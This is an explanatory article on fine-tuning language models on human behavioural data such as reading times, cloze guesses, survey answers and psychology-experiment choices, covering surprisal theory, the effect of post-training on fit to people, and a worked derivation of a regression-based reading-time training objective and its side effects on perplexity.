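# Fine-tuning language models on human behavioural data, and its effects on their other capabilities

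## What does it mean to fine-tune a language model on human behaviour?

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the text so far. Developers train it to do this on a very large amount of text. Fine-tuning on human behavioural data is a later, much smaller round of training in which the target is a record of what people did, such as how long they looked at a word, which word they guessed would come next, what they told a pollster, or which key they pressed in a psychology experiment. The model's probabilities should then fit those people's behaviour more closely.

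Studies differ on whether fine-tuning a language model on human behaviour harms its other abilities. *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (Kiegeland, Wilcox and colleagues, 2024) fitted models to reading times and found that they became worse at predicting ordinary text. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (Yoshida, Isono and colleagues, 2026) adapted the same method to a different set of sentences and found the models' general abilities intact.

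### Surprisal and perplexity

Most of this work uses a word's surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that word based on the words before it. With base-two logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits. A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of one bit, a word with probability 1/4 has two bits, and a word with probability 1 has zero.

Take the sentence "The dog barked", with invented numbers. Suppose a model gives "The" a probability of 1/4 at the start, "dog" 1/32 after "The", and "barked" 1/4 after "The dog". The surprisals are 2, 5 and 2 bits, which average 3. Perplexity is two to the power of that average, here 8, the same uncertainty as a fair draw among eight words. The better a model predicts text, the lower its perplexity. (Real models often split a word into pieces, in which case the surprisals of the pieces add up to the surprisal of the word.)

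Surprisal is also used in a psychological theory of reading. In *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model*, Hale (2001) proposed that the effort of reading a word grows with its surprisal. One example is "the horse raced past the barn fell". English speakers take "raced" as the main verb, stumble at "fell", and have to reinterpret the sentence as being about a horse that somebody raced. Hale wrote a small grammar with a probability for each rule and, at each word, added up the probabilities of all the analyses still possible. This total drops more than tenfold at "fell". The logarithm of that drop is the word's surprisal, so the theory predicts a long pause at "fell", where readers do pause.

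Levy (2007; in print 2008), in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, derived surprisal from a different starting point. In this account, a reader holds a probability distribution over all complete interpretations of the sentence and updates it at every word. The work of an update is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new distribution and the old one, which is zero when the two are the same and grows as they differ more. A new word eliminates every interpretation that does not contain it in that position. The remaining interpretations keep their proportions to one another, so the probability of each rises by the same factor, one divided by the probability the word had before it was read. The divergence is the logarithm of that factor, which is the word's surprisal.

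This proof does not depend on the internal structure of the interpretations. Two models that assign the same word probabilities therefore predict the same reading effort, even if they compute those probabilities differently, so a neural network with no explicit grammar can be used to model a reader.

Using the logarithm of a word's probability, rather than the probability itself, changes how much effort we should expect the word to take. *Clozing the Gap* (Nair and Oh, 2026) describes an experiment with 216 triplets of sentences, in which the same word appears after three different openings. In one triplet the word is "glasses", and the sentence begins "Her vision is terrible", "She looks very different" or "Her mother was adamant". Across the triplets, people guess the word about 91%, 20% and 1% of the time, which corresponds to a surprisal of 0.14, 2.3 and 6.6 bits. If effort followed raw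 probability, the step from 91% to 20% would add almost four times as much effort as the step from 20% to 1%. If effort follows surprisal, the second step adds about twice as much as the first.

The broader evidence favours a logarithmic relation between a word's predictability and its reading time, although the psychologists who built these sentences reported a linear effect of raw probability. *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time* (Shain, Meister and colleagues, 2024) analysed over 2.2 million data points from six English datasets and found that the logarithmic relation fits best. *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages* (Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) found that surprisal improves the prediction of reading times in every language tested.

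### How training changes a model

Training uses a loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the target. The training program makes a small change to each weight to lower the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. In pretraining, the loss is the average surprisal of the next word in the corpus, and the result is a base model. Fine-tuning starts from the weights of a trained model and continues training on a smaller, chosen dataset, often with a different loss.

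A few thousand reading times can pull a model a long way from what it learned from billions of words. One restraint is a KL penalty, which charges the model for moving its next-word probabilities away from those of the original. In the version that Kiegeland and colleagues use, training maximises

r(θ) − λ · KL(p_ref ‖ p_θ),

where r(θ) rewards the fit to people, p_ref is the original model, p_θ is the model in training, and λ sets the price of departure. At λ = 0 there is no restraint. At a very large λ the model hardly moves, and it gains little fit.

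With a low-rank adapter, training instead freezes the original weights and adjusts only a small added set. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, a rank-8 adapter consists of two thin tables, 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000, whose product is added to the original table. Training then adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built their model Centaur this way, with adapters amounting to 0.15% of the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model. An adapter limits the form of a change to the weights but does not penalise its size, so a model with few trainable weights can still end up with probabilities very different from the original model's.

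### What researchers measure in people, and what they match it to

**Reading times.** An eye tracker records where a reader's eyes rest and for how long. First fixation duration is the length of the first look at a word. Gaze duration is the total length of all looks before the eyes first leave the word, and total fixation time also includes later returns. Wilcox and colleagues concentrate on gaze duration because later text can influence the returns. Self-paced reading needs only a keyboard. The reader presses a key to see each new word, and the computer records the time between presses. This method is less precise than eye tracking because readers often slow down one or two words after a hard word.

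These datasets are small by the standards of machine learning. For the widely used Provo corpus, 84 people read 55 short paragraphs, totalling 2,746 words, while an eye tracker recorded their gaze.

A regression usually links a language model's probabilities to human reading times. It predicts the reading time of each word from the word's length, frequency and surprisal under the model. The model's predictive power for reading times is how much surprisal improves this regression over length and frequency alone, usually on words held out from the fitting. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights so that its surprisals reduce the regression's errors. *To Words and Beyond* (2026) instead fine-tunes models to output the measured value directly, for sentence memorability as well as reading times. Success at this task shows that the information can be recovered from the model, but it does not make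 the model's next-word predictions any more like a reader's.

In a cloze task, people see the beginning of a sentence and supply the next word. The share of people who give a word is treated as its probability, which corresponds to the model's next-word probability. For the Provo paragraphs, 478 people produced about forty guesses per word, so the smallest share above zero is 2.5%, and often nobody guesses the word that actually comes next. This is a problem because, as Yoshida and colleagues explain, the distance from 0.0001 to 0.0099 on a logarithmic scale is the same as the distance from 0.01 to 0.99. Guesses are therefore least informative about improbable words, where surprisal theory predicts large differences in effort.

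People can also rate sentences on a scale, or answer survey questions. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) gives the model a multiple-choice question and a description of a group, such as people who live in the southern United States. One question asks how likely it is these days that a woman will lose a job or promotion to an equally or less qualified man, with four options from "very likely" to "very unlikely" and a fifth for refusing to answer. Training moves the model's probabilities for the letters A to E towards the shares of the group that chose each option, using the KL divergence between the two as the loss. The KL penalty uses the same formula, but to keep the model near its original probabilities.

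Psychologists have run thousands of experiments in which people pick a slot machine, accept a gamble or sort objects into categories. To fine-tune a model on these experiments, researchers write out each participant's session as text, with instructions, stimuli and responses in order. The collection Psych-101 holds about 10.7 million choices by some 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) introduced its successor, Psych-201, in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. It has 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) mixes scenario experiments with personality questionnaires and personal writing, in 288,307 person records.

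Fine-tuning on human behaviour trains the model to give a higher probability to the response that the participant made. Only those responses count towards the loss, so predicting the wording of the instructions does not reduce the loss. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) applies the same method to fourteen base models, the smallest with 135 million parameters.

The standard score is the negative log-likelihood, the average surprisal of the answers people gave. It does not reach zero when people differ. Suppose that 70 of 100 people choose the left-hand option, 30 choose the right-hand one, and nothing in the transcript distinguishes the two groups. A model that gives "left" a probability of 0.7 scores 0.61 (in natural logarithms), the lowest score possible here. A model that gives "left" a probability of 0.99 also predicts the majority choice correctly, but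 it scores 1.39 because it gives the right-hand option a probability of only 0.01. Training on individual choices therefore also teaches the model the spread of answers, if the data include enough people.

### The difference from training on preferences

Most of the human data used in modern language models differs from behavioural measurements such as gaze duration. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and mark the better one, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. Direct preference optimisation, a later method, trains on such pairs without a separate reward model. Neither method fits a gaze duration of 240 milliseconds, which is a quantity rather than a preference between two answers, so Kiegeland and colleagues had to derive a new objective.

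People also play a different role in the two methods. In preference training they judge the model's output, whereas in behavioural fine-tuning they are the subjects the model is trained to imitate, including their mistakes. In a sample transcript from Psych-201, a participant has to press E if a string of letters is an English word and R if it is not. The participant presses R for "seaplane", so R is the training target even though it is the wrong answer.

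The literature uses "alignment" both for similarity to what people do and for compliance with what people want, which causes confusion. Binz and colleagues call the first "behavioural alignment" and distinguish it from the second. The two do not always improve together. In the Psych-201 comparisons, the post-training that turns a base model into an assistant or reasoner almost always made it worse at predicting human responses.

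### Reasons for doing it

One reason to fine-tune a language model on human behaviour comes from the study of reading. Surprisal theory concerns the probabilities in a reader's head, which nobody can observe, so researchers have had to use those of a model trained on text instead. When the model's surprisals fail to predict reading times, either the theory is wrong or the model is a poor substitute for the reader. Fine-tuning offers a way to build a better substitute. Yoshida and colleagues use it to ask whether any neural language model could account for the long pauses at words like "fell".

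There is a serious objection to treating success as support for the theory. Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, shows that some language model fits any pattern of reading difficulty whatever. Let d(u | c) be the difficulty of word u in context c, and define

q(u | c) = exp(−d(u | c)) / Σ exp(−d(u′ | c)),

where the sum runs over all words u′ that could have come next. The surprisal of u under q is then d(u | c) plus a term that depends only on the context, and the theory already allows a baseline of that kind. Under mild conditions q is a proper language model. Cotterell concludes that the choice of model needs grounds independent of the reading data, such as known limits of human memory. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) makes a related complaint, that researchers now often equate the theory with whatever probabilities a large language model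 yields.

The argument seems right that a good fit to the tuning data can prove very little. But the construction needs a difficulty value for every word that could have appeared, and an experiment measures only the words that did. Many different models are therefore compatible with the same reading times but make different predictions about new sentences. A fitted model can still fail on those sentences, so testing it on them provides some evidence.

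Other researchers want simulated participants. Suh and colleagues suggest that a model could help survey designers pilot a questionnaire or see which groups to sample more heavily, though they do not propose it as a replacement for respondents. Binz and colleagues mention practice patients for psychiatrists, simulated pupils for planning a curriculum, and forecasts of how the public will respond to a policy. A model that always gave the right answer would be of little help for these uses. The Centaur paper also aims for a single model of cognition that covers many kinds of task, whereas most existing theories cover one.

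Researchers also fine-tune on human data in the hope of improving language models. Eye movements carry information about which words matter in a sentence, and some earlier work found that training with eye-tracking or brain data improved performance on language tasks. Kiegeland and colleagues looked for such a benefit and did not find one.

### Calibration and the other side effects

A model is calibrated to the truth if about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80% are correct, and likewise for other probabilities. It is calibrated to people if its probabilities match the shares of people who give each answer. Only the second kind of calibration applies to matters of taste, but the two can conflict when a question has a right answer. For example, suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many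 people say ten. If 60 in 100 people say ten, a model calibrated to those people gives that wrong answer a probability of 0.6, which is the share of people who say it and shouldn't be read as the chance that it is correct.

Perplexity is the side effect that researchers check most directly. It can be expected to rise because the words that slow readers down are part of the text, and a model whose surprisal increases at those words becomes worse at predicting that text. But perplexity does not have to rise. The regression depends on the pattern of surprisals across words, not their overall level, so a model can also improve its fit by lowering its surprisal at words that people read quickly.

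Researchers usually test grammar separately with BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". The score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. General benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning show whether the model has kept its earlier abilities. Samples of its writing can reveal damage that multiple-choice tests miss, such as repetition.

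Fine-tuning can improve or worsen a model's predictions on new data, and its effects can transfer to different degrees. A model tuned on one experiment may predict the behaviour of new participants in that experiment, of people doing the same task with a different cover story, or of people doing a kind of task that wasn't in its training data. A model tuned on newspaper articles may or may not predict how people read fiction.

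## Why does ordinary training not already give humanlike predictions?

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict text, which readers also do, but models that predict text better do not always match readers better. In 2018, Goodkind and Bicknell found that surprisal's power to predict reading times rose linearly as models improved. From about 2022, studies of larger models began to find that it fell as models improved.

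### Reading times

Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, measured how well surprisal predicts reading times at different points in training. They used eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, which were all trained on the same text in the same order, about 300 billion tokens (words or word pieces), with copies saved along the way. They computed surprisals from the saved copies and compared them with the reading times of 181 people who read stories word by word, and of ten who read newspaper editorials under an eye tracker. For most of the models, the fit improved until about two billion tokens and then worsened. Model size made no systematic difference at the peak, but by the end of training, each step up in size made the fit worse.

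They also trained some much smaller models. The fit of the smallest peaked later, at about four billion tokens, and then stayed level. Plotted against perplexity, the fit of models of all sizes followed a single curve, which suggests that fit depends on how well a model predicts text, regardless of whether that comes from size or training.

One proposed cause is that large models have learned many more facts than most people. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) gives the example "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo". A reader who doesn't know the fact will slow down at "Tupelo", but a large model has learned it from its training text and gives the word a high probability. An English-speaking child meets at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Llama 3 was trained on up to 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. In earlier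 regressions, larger models underestimated reading times most at names, nouns and adjectives, though Oh and Linzen call this evidence preliminary and correlational. They also propose a second cause, that models have better short-term memory than people. When a passage repeats, a model can give the repeated words a probability near one, but people don't speed up nearly as much.

Memorisation of the test passages, many of which are online, does not explain why larger models fit human reading data worse. In *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025) trained three new models on text that shared no more than 11 consecutive tokens with any passage in five English reading corpora. The larger models still fitted worse on all five. When the researchers then deliberately trained the models on the passages, perplexity and fit both fell, and both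 fell further in the larger models, so leaked text would exaggerate the pattern.

*N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) offers a different explanation, that readers rely on simple statistics of short word sequences. An n-gram model predicts a word from counts of such sequences. A bigram model uses only the previous word, and a trigram model uses the previous two. Neural models resemble these simple models early in training. In Pythia, the resemblance to bigrams and trigrams peaks at around two billion tokens, the same point at which the model best fits reading times. Readers plausibly rely on such shallow statistics because they have little time to process each word. People usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word, and the eye needs over 100 milliseconds to prepare its next jump. It must start preparing to leave a word within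 about 450 milliseconds of landing on the previous one, while the brain is still retrieving the previous word's meaning.

Across three model families and two eye-tracking corpora, the checkpoints saved during training that most resembled n-gram models also tended to match human reading times best. For gaze duration in the Provo corpus, the correlation between Pythia's similarity to a bigram model and its fit to reading times was 0.993. This is weaker evidence of a link than it appears, because any two quantities that rise and fall together during training will correlate strongly, whatever the reason.

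Work from autumn 2026 shows that the decline is less universal than it seemed. For *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a Chinese counterpart of Pythia in five sizes and tested it on three corpora of Mandarin reading data. The table shows how much surprisal from models late in training improved the log-likelihood of a regression predicting total reading time. The figures grow with the number of observations, so they are comparable only within a row.

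| Text (Zhu and colleagues) | 14M | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

On the novel, predictions keep improving as models get larger, but on the encyclopedia-style passages the largest model has lost most of its predictive power. The n-gram explanation doesn't account for this difference. In the largest model, the correlation with trigram surprisal dropped by the same amount from its peak (0.19) on the novel and on the news, but the fit to total reading time fell by only 3% on the novel, against 24% on the news. Zhu and colleagues leave open whether genre is responsible, as they have only one narrative text. Genre seems unlikely to be the whole answer, because the English GECO corpus uses the same Agatha Christie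 novel and Oh and colleagues found the usual decline there.

*Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference* (Kajikawa, Ai and colleagues, 2026) found that the second-smallest of GPT-2's four sizes consistently predicted reading times better than the smallest on OneStop, a large English eye-tracking corpus released in 2025. This is an exception even within English, where researchers had come to regard the smallest as the best predictor. The paper's main experiment, which gave GPT-2 between 1 and 1,023 tokens of preceding text, also complicates the idea that models remember too much of the text. On most datasets the fit to reading times had a small peak at two to four tokens, dipped, and then rose to its highest level at roughly 500 to 1,000. Replacing repeated mentions of people and things with pronouns reduced the advantage of the long context by 20% to 40%. Readers evidently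 keep track of who is who over many paragraphs, and a model has to do the same to predict where they slow down.

Whether larger models fit human data better also depends on which quantity researchers take from the model. *Scaling, but not instruction tuning, increases large language models’ alignment* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared attention weights, which set how much a model draws on each earlier word, with readers' backward eye movements and brain scans. Larger models fitted better, across a range from 7 to 65 billion parameters. But *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data* (2025) reports that larger models do worse when researchers use the models' internal vectors and correct for larger models having longer ones. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) finds that surprisal from larger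 models also fits brain scans less well, and *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) examines predictions read from a model's inner layers. The claim that better models predict human reading less well is therefore safest when limited to surprisal from the final layer, on many but not all corpora.

### Choices in experiments

Psych-201 tests how well a model predicts what people do in hundreds of experiments, whereas reading times test its predictions of a text. Binz and colleagues used Psych-201 to compare base models with their post-trained versions in the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families. They held back a tenth of the participants in each dataset, up to 100 people, and scored each model by the negative log-likelihood of those people's responses. They reported effect sizes in Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. Post-training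 made the fit worse by 0.14 for reasoning models, 0.11 for instruction-tuned models (which learn to follow users' requests) and 0.07 for models extended to handle images.

Even 0.2 is a small effect by the usual convention, but the gap was strikingly consistent. The base model did better in almost every direct comparison, and the gap appeared in every domain of psychology in the collection. It was widest in reasoning and psycholinguistics. The result for reasoning makes sense because post-training rewards correct answers, while people often rely on rules of thumb.

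The gap between instruction-tuned Qwen models and their own base models has also grown with each generation, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models got better at predicting people over the same generations, so the growing gap doesn't show that the newest assistants predict people worse than the older ones did.

Overconfidence may partly explain why post-training worsens models' log-likelihood. But overconfidence alone would leave their top choices, and so their accuracy, unchanged. Binz and colleagues found that accuracy also fell on the experiments with discrete options, so post-training must also change which option gets the highest probability.

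Prompting did not close the gap. Putting the transcripts into the usual chat format made the assistants' predictions worse, and telling a model the participant's age, nationality or diagnosis made almost no difference. Further training can improve predictions, as it did for Centaur, which was tuned on human choices.

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 human decisions in games with several rounds, such as haggling over a price or a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The base model predicted people's decisions better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. In games played only once, however, the post-trained model predicted better in 57 of 71 comparisons, and in choices between two lotteries it did so in 62 of 90. The advantage even switched within bargaining games, where post-trained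 models predicted the first round better in 61 comparisons and worse in 32, but later rounds better in only 4 and worse in 82.

They argue that post-training makes a model predict what people approve of or what a textbook recommends. People often do roughly that in one-off decisions. In games with repeated rounds, they also retaliate, return favours and hold grudges, and the base model predicts this behaviour better. Post-trained models did not do worse everywhere, as they should have if post-training had simply made them forget what they knew about people.

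This partly conflicts with Psych-201, where the gap extends to risky choices. The scoring may be part of the reason. Shapira and colleagues use the correlation between a model's probabilities and people's choices, which is less affected when the probabilities are all too extreme, whereas the negative log-likelihood penalises such probabilities heavily. Psych-201 transcripts also include the whole session so far, so even a simple gamble often comes with a record of earlier trials.

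### Post-training and reading times

Binz and colleagues cite research on reading in support of the same conclusion, but that evidence is weaker. *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin, 2023) tested 26 models, some instruction-tuned, on two English corpora. Instruction tuning tended to worsen the fit of LLaMA-2 and GPT-3.5 and somewhat improved that of Falcon. *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (2023) reports no general improvement for reading times, and Gao and colleagues found no difference between base and tuned models of the same size in their fit to backward eye movements.

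Another result from Kuribayashi and colleagues shows that a model can get worse at predicting text without becoming more like a reader. Instruction tuning usually made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, perplexity on the newspaper editorials doubled, from 76 to 153. Among base models, higher perplexity went with a better fit to readers, but here the fit got worse. In 32 of 34 comparisons, instruction-tuned models fit readers less well than would be expected of base models with the same perplexity.

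### Do the two findings agree?

Newer base models predict people's choices better, but larger models often predict reading times worse. Both can be true because the two tasks require different predictions. In a transcript from Psych-201, the participant's response is the next piece of text. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text that people produced, so general progress at that task should carry over to predicting these responses. In a reading study, an author wrote the next word, and the model is used to predict how much that word slows a reader who didn't know it was coming. Those predictions can easily get worse as the model gets better at predicting the author's words.

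That is an interpretation based on a loose comparison. Oh and Schuler varied size and training length within one model family, while successive Qwen generations also differ in many other ways.

### From correlation to intervention

Longer training makes Pythia models fit reading times less well, since the saved copies of each model differ only in how long they trained. But longer training also teaches the model more facts, makes it better at copying from earlier text and moves its predictions away from n-gram statistics, and any of these changes could be responsible for the worse fit. Comparing a base model with its assistant version has a similar weakness, because developers pursue several goals in post-training. The link between predicting text well and fitting human behaviour poorly is so far only a correlation across models.

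In the experiments above, the fit fell when Oh and colleagues lowered perplexity by training on the test passages, and it did not reliably improve when instruction tuning raised perplexity. Neither experiment shows what happens to perplexity when researchers deliberately make a model more like human readers.

Fine-tuning on behaviour can test whether a humanlike model has to predict text badly, because researchers can raise one model's fit to people and then measure what else changes. Kiegeland and colleagues were the first to use this method to produce the inverse relation between fit to people and text prediction. Yoshida and colleagues trained on sentences like "the horse raced past the barn fell" and also improved the fit to ordinary reading, while the smallest GPT-2's perplexity on a corpus of stories rose from 53 to 80. However, their training objective works mainly by increasing surprisal,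 which would raise perplexity even if a humanlike model could predict text well. Other objectives might not have this effect, and a single method that improved the fit without raising perplexity would prove that the rise is avoidable.

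## How is a model fitted to reading times, and what does it lose?

Kiegeland and colleagues turned the regression that links surprisal to reading times into a training objective. They then checked how training on it affected the model's perplexity, grammar and writing.

### The training objective

In each training step, a linear regression predicts the reading times of a batch of words from their surprisal, length and frequency, plus a constant. The regression uses the negative logarithm of each word's overall frequency, so rarer words have higher values.

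Let ψ be the column of N reading times in the batch, and let X be the table of predictors, with one row per word. The regression uses the coefficients β that minimise

‖ψ − Xβ‖² + ρ‖β‖².

The first term is the sum of the squared errors. The second is a charge for large coefficients, which makes this a ridge regression. Kiegeland and colleagues set ρ to 0.00001, just enough to guarantee a single solution. At the minimum the derivative is zero, so

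−2Xᵀ(ψ − Xβ) + 2ρβ = 0,

and solving for β gives

β* = (XᵀX + ρI)⁻¹Xᵀψ,

where I is the identity matrix. The reward for the language model is the average squared error that remains, with a minus sign:

r(θ) = −(1/N) ‖ψ − Xβ*‖².

One column of X holds the model's surprisals, which depend on its weights θ, so the best coefficients β* also depend on θ. The formula above gives β* in one step, and the training program can differentiate through it to compute how a small change in each weight would change the reward, taking into account how the regression readjusts when the surprisals change.

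Direct preference optimisation inspired this design. That method uses a statistical model of which of two answers a person will prefer. Developers can write this model in terms of the language model's own probabilities, so they never train it separately. Kiegeland and colleagues replaced the preference model with a linear regression.

The full objective subtracts the KL penalty, λ · KL(p_ref ‖ p_θ), from the reward. This divergence is the average of log p_ref − log p_θ over words drawn from the original model, so it measures how much higher the surprisal of those words is, on average, under the tuned model than under the original. The objective therefore directly penalises worse text prediction, at least on the kind of text the original model generates.

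In theory, the reward is also an average over text sampled from the original model. Kiegeland and colleagues had no eye-tracking data for such text, so they trained on passages written by people.

### A worked example

Suppose that people read "The dog barked all night" with gaze durations of 180, 220, 240, 200 and 160 milliseconds, and that a model gives the five words surprisals of 2, 5, 2, 4 and 2 bits. The average is 3 bits and the perplexity is 8. To keep the arithmetic short, leave out length and frequency, and ignore the tiny ρ. The best-fitting line is then

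reading time = 177.5 + 7.5 × surprisal.

It predicts 192.5 milliseconds for "barked", which took people 240. The average squared error over the five words is 710.

The formula for the reward also shows which surprisals training will change. If e is a word's reading time minus the regression's prediction, and β is the coefficient for surprisal, the derivative of the reward with respect to that word's surprisal is

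(2/N) · β · e.

Readjusting the coefficients can be ignored here, because near a minimum a small change in them makes almost no difference. In this example (2/N) · β is 3, and the derivatives for the five words are −37.5, 15, 142.5, −22.5 and −97.5. Training therefore pushes surprisal up most at "barked", which people read more slowly than the line predicts, and down most at "night", which they read faster than it predicts.

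The table shows the effect of raising the surprisal of "barked" from 2 bits to 7, and then of also shifting or stretching all five surprisals together.

| Surprisals in the example | The | dog | barked | all | night | Perplexity | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 710 |
| "barked" raised by 5 bits | 2 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 16 | 49 |
| Same, then every word lowered by 1 bit | 1 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 49 |
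| "barked" raised, then every surprisal doubled | 4 | 10 | 14 | 8 | 4 | 256 | 49 |

### Why the reward does not protect text prediction

The last three rows of the table fit the readers equally well, but their perplexities range from 8 to 256. This follows from the use of a regression. If every surprisal s becomes a·s + b, the regression can divide its coefficient by a and adjust its constant, and its predictions stay exactly as they were:

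α + β·s = (α − β·b/a) + (β/a)·(a·s + b).

The reward therefore does not depend on the overall level or spread of the surprisals, both of which strongly affect perplexity. In the full regression, adding any multiple of a word's length or frequency to its surprisal also leaves the reward unchanged, apart from a negligible effect of the ridge term, which is set to 0.00001. This is an inference from the formula rather than a result that Kiegeland and colleagues report.

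The reward also depends only on the words in the text. When the probability of "barked" falls from 1/4 to 1/128, the difference has to go to other words. It could go to "growled", which a reader might well expect, or to "of", which makes no sense there, and the reward would be the same. Only the KL penalty depends on the probabilities of words that did not occur.

The reward pushes some surprisals up and others down, with no net push on the average. The five derivatives in the example add up to zero, as they do in any regression with a constant, because its errors cancel out. An increase in perplexity therefore needs another explanation, and two are plausible. Pretraining has already brought the model's average surprisal close to the lowest it can reach, so a change made for some other purpose is more likely to raise it than to lower it. Surprisal also can't fall below zero but has no upper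 limit, so a word at 0.2 bits can lose at most 0.2, while a word that slows readers down can gain any amount.

There is some direct evidence that training exploits the regression's adjustable coefficients. Yoshida and colleagues, who adapted the method to garden-path sentences, estimated the coefficients on ordinary words and applied them to the difficult ones. In preliminary runs, the model lowered its surprisals on the ordinary words. This raised the number of milliseconds per bit, which inflated the predicted slowdown at the difficult words without requiring higher surprisals on those words. Yoshida and colleagues prevented this by adding a penalty for moving the coefficients away from their starting values.

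### How they ran the experiments

Kiegeland and colleagues tuned the small, medium and large versions of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, with 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. They used English eye-tracking data from the Provo, Dundee and ZuCo corpora. In Dundee, ten people read newspaper articles from *The Independent*. In ZuCo, which combines two datasets with 12 and 18 readers, people read Wikipedia sentences and film reviews. The target was each word's gaze duration, averaged over readers.

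They set aside 40% of each corpus for testing and trained on 70% of the rest, drawn at random in three different ways. This gave about 20,900 training words for Dundee, 7,800 for ZuCo and 1,100 for Provo. They tuned a model on each corpus and tested it on all three, which makes nine pairs of training and test corpora for each model size.

Each run had 5,000 steps with a batch size of one, apparently one sentence. If so, a run on Provo used each of its 56 training sentences about 90 times, and a run on Dundee used each of its 980 about five times. The regression in each step would also have had to estimate four coefficients from about 20 words. With so few words, chance patterns in the reading times can strongly affect the coefficients, and therefore the direction in which the model's weights move.

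Two further choices probably limited the fit. The models processed each sentence without the text before it, although most of the readers had seen that text. The regression also left out the surprisal of the preceding words, although a hard word can slow people down on the next one. Kiegeland and colleagues argue that this omission matters less in eye tracking than in self-paced reading, but they list both choices as limitations.

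### How much the fit improved

Every 50 steps, they computed the model's surprisals on the test data and fitted new regressions there, each time using four fifths of the words to predict reading times for the remaining fifth. They used these regressions to calculate the model's predictive power, measured in log-likelihood. The table gives the percentage increase in predictive power from the start of training to the best point, averaged over the three runs. The first figure in each cell is for training without a KL penalty and the second is for λ = 500.

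| Trained on → tested on | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dundee → Dundee | 42.9 / 30.7 | 32.8 / 25.5 | 55.3 / 28.3 |
| Provo → Provo | 24.8 / 11.0 | 15.6 / 10.0 | 45.3 / 18.7 |
| ZuCo → ZuCo | 61.2 / 41.1 | 41.8 / 29.9 | 81.4 / 35.2 |
| Dundee → Provo | 17.8 / 10.5 | 4.9 / 6.9 | 31.4 / 24.9 |
| Dundee → ZuCo | 24.5 / 20.0 | 12.0 / 9.5 | 36.6 / 16.9 |
| Provo → Dundee | 29.9 / 19.3 | 24.2 / 5.6 | 23.3 / 12.7 |
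| Provo → ZuCo | 20.1 / 25.3 | 5.7 / 11.2 | 15.0 / 16.1 |
| ZuCo → Dundee | 16.6 / 13.2 | 11.1 / 5.2 | 9.1 / 8.6 |
| ZuCo → Provo | 2.0 / 2.6 | 6.5 / 7.4 | 2.1 / 11.1 |

Without a penalty, the gains range from 2.0% to 81.4%. They average about 45% when the test sentences come from the training corpus and 16% when they come from a different one. The gains on a different corpus are better evidence that the models learned something about reading in general, because test sentences from the training corpus had the same readers as the training sentences and often came from the same articles.

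These percentage gains are large, but the quantities are small. The biggest gain took GPT-2 large from 0.0117 to 0.0212 nats per word on ZuCo (a nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits). By the standard formula for a linear regression, surprisal went from explaining about 2.3% of the variation that length and frequency left unexplained to explaining about 4.2% of it after tuning.

The small base also makes some other percentages meaningless. Before fine-tuning, surprisal had almost no power to predict first fixation durations. GPT-2 large improved by 1,397% on Dundee for this measure, but the three runs varied widely, and prediction error tended to rise for models tuned on ZuCo. Gains for total reading durations were more like those for gaze duration, ranging from 0.2% to 87%.

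GPT-2 large gained most partly because it had the worst fit before tuning, in line with the earlier finding that larger models fit reading times less well. On all three corpora, GPT-2 large tuned on the same corpus fit reading times better than the untuned GPT-2 small. The tuned GPT-2 small still fit best of all.

The reporting method inflates every figure in the table. Kiegeland and colleagues evaluated each run 100 times, once every 50 steps, and reported its highest score on the test data. A gain measured this way cannot be negative. A fairer procedure would choose the stopping point on separate data and then score the model once on the test set.

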